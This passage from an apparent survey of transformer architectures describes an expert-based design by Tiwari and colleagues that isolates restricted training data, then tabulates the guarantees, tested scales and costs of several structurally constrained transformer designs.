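Tiwari and colleagues built the system from GPT-2 and OPT. It took at most 1.9% longer to answer than a model without the protection, provided the experts ran in parallel. Its perplexity was 38% better on text and 44 to 62% better on code than that of a model trained only on public data. This comparison shows the gain over leaving the restricted data out, but not the accuracy lost relative to a single model trained on all the data. The number of experts grows with the number of domains, and they say that training one for each of millions of users could be prohibitively expensive.

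The guarantee doesn't separate the permitted experts from each other, or the heads and layers inside an expert. It works because the list of modules to leave out is fixed before the system starts. Modules that have to work together on the same text need one of the other designs.

### The designs compared

The baselines and tasks differ, so the costs in the last column can't be ranked directly.

| Design | What it guarantees exactly | Scale tested | Cost or benefit |
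|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Programs | All frame conditions; each head reads three variables | Small tasks; sentences of up to 64 words | Similar to standard transformers on text; over 50 points worse on the hardest small task |
| Discrete Transformer | All frame conditions; each module reads a few numbers | Small tasks | 20 of 24 whole-number tasks solved perfectly; no matched transformer |
| Dual-Stream Transformer, two streams | Attention and feed-forward layers don't overwrite each other | 23 to 29 million parameters | Error 3.5% higher |
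| Dual-Stream Transformer, independent blocks | Heads copy and write only within their own blocks, but attend using all blocks | 23 to 29 million parameters | Error 7.9% higher than with two streams alone |
| Reversible networks | No layer reads the part it writes | Image and language models | Less memory, but layers run again during training |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Many zero virtual weights between single neurons | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Worse predictions for the same total size; very inefficient |
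| Multi-Head Attention Residuals | No layer changes a stored output | Up to 1 billion parameters from scratch | Error 2 to 5% lower; training at 55 to 88% of normal speed |
| Experts for separate data | Forbidden training data can't affect the output | GPT-2 and OPT | At most 1.9% slower; perplexity 38 to 62% better than with public data alone |
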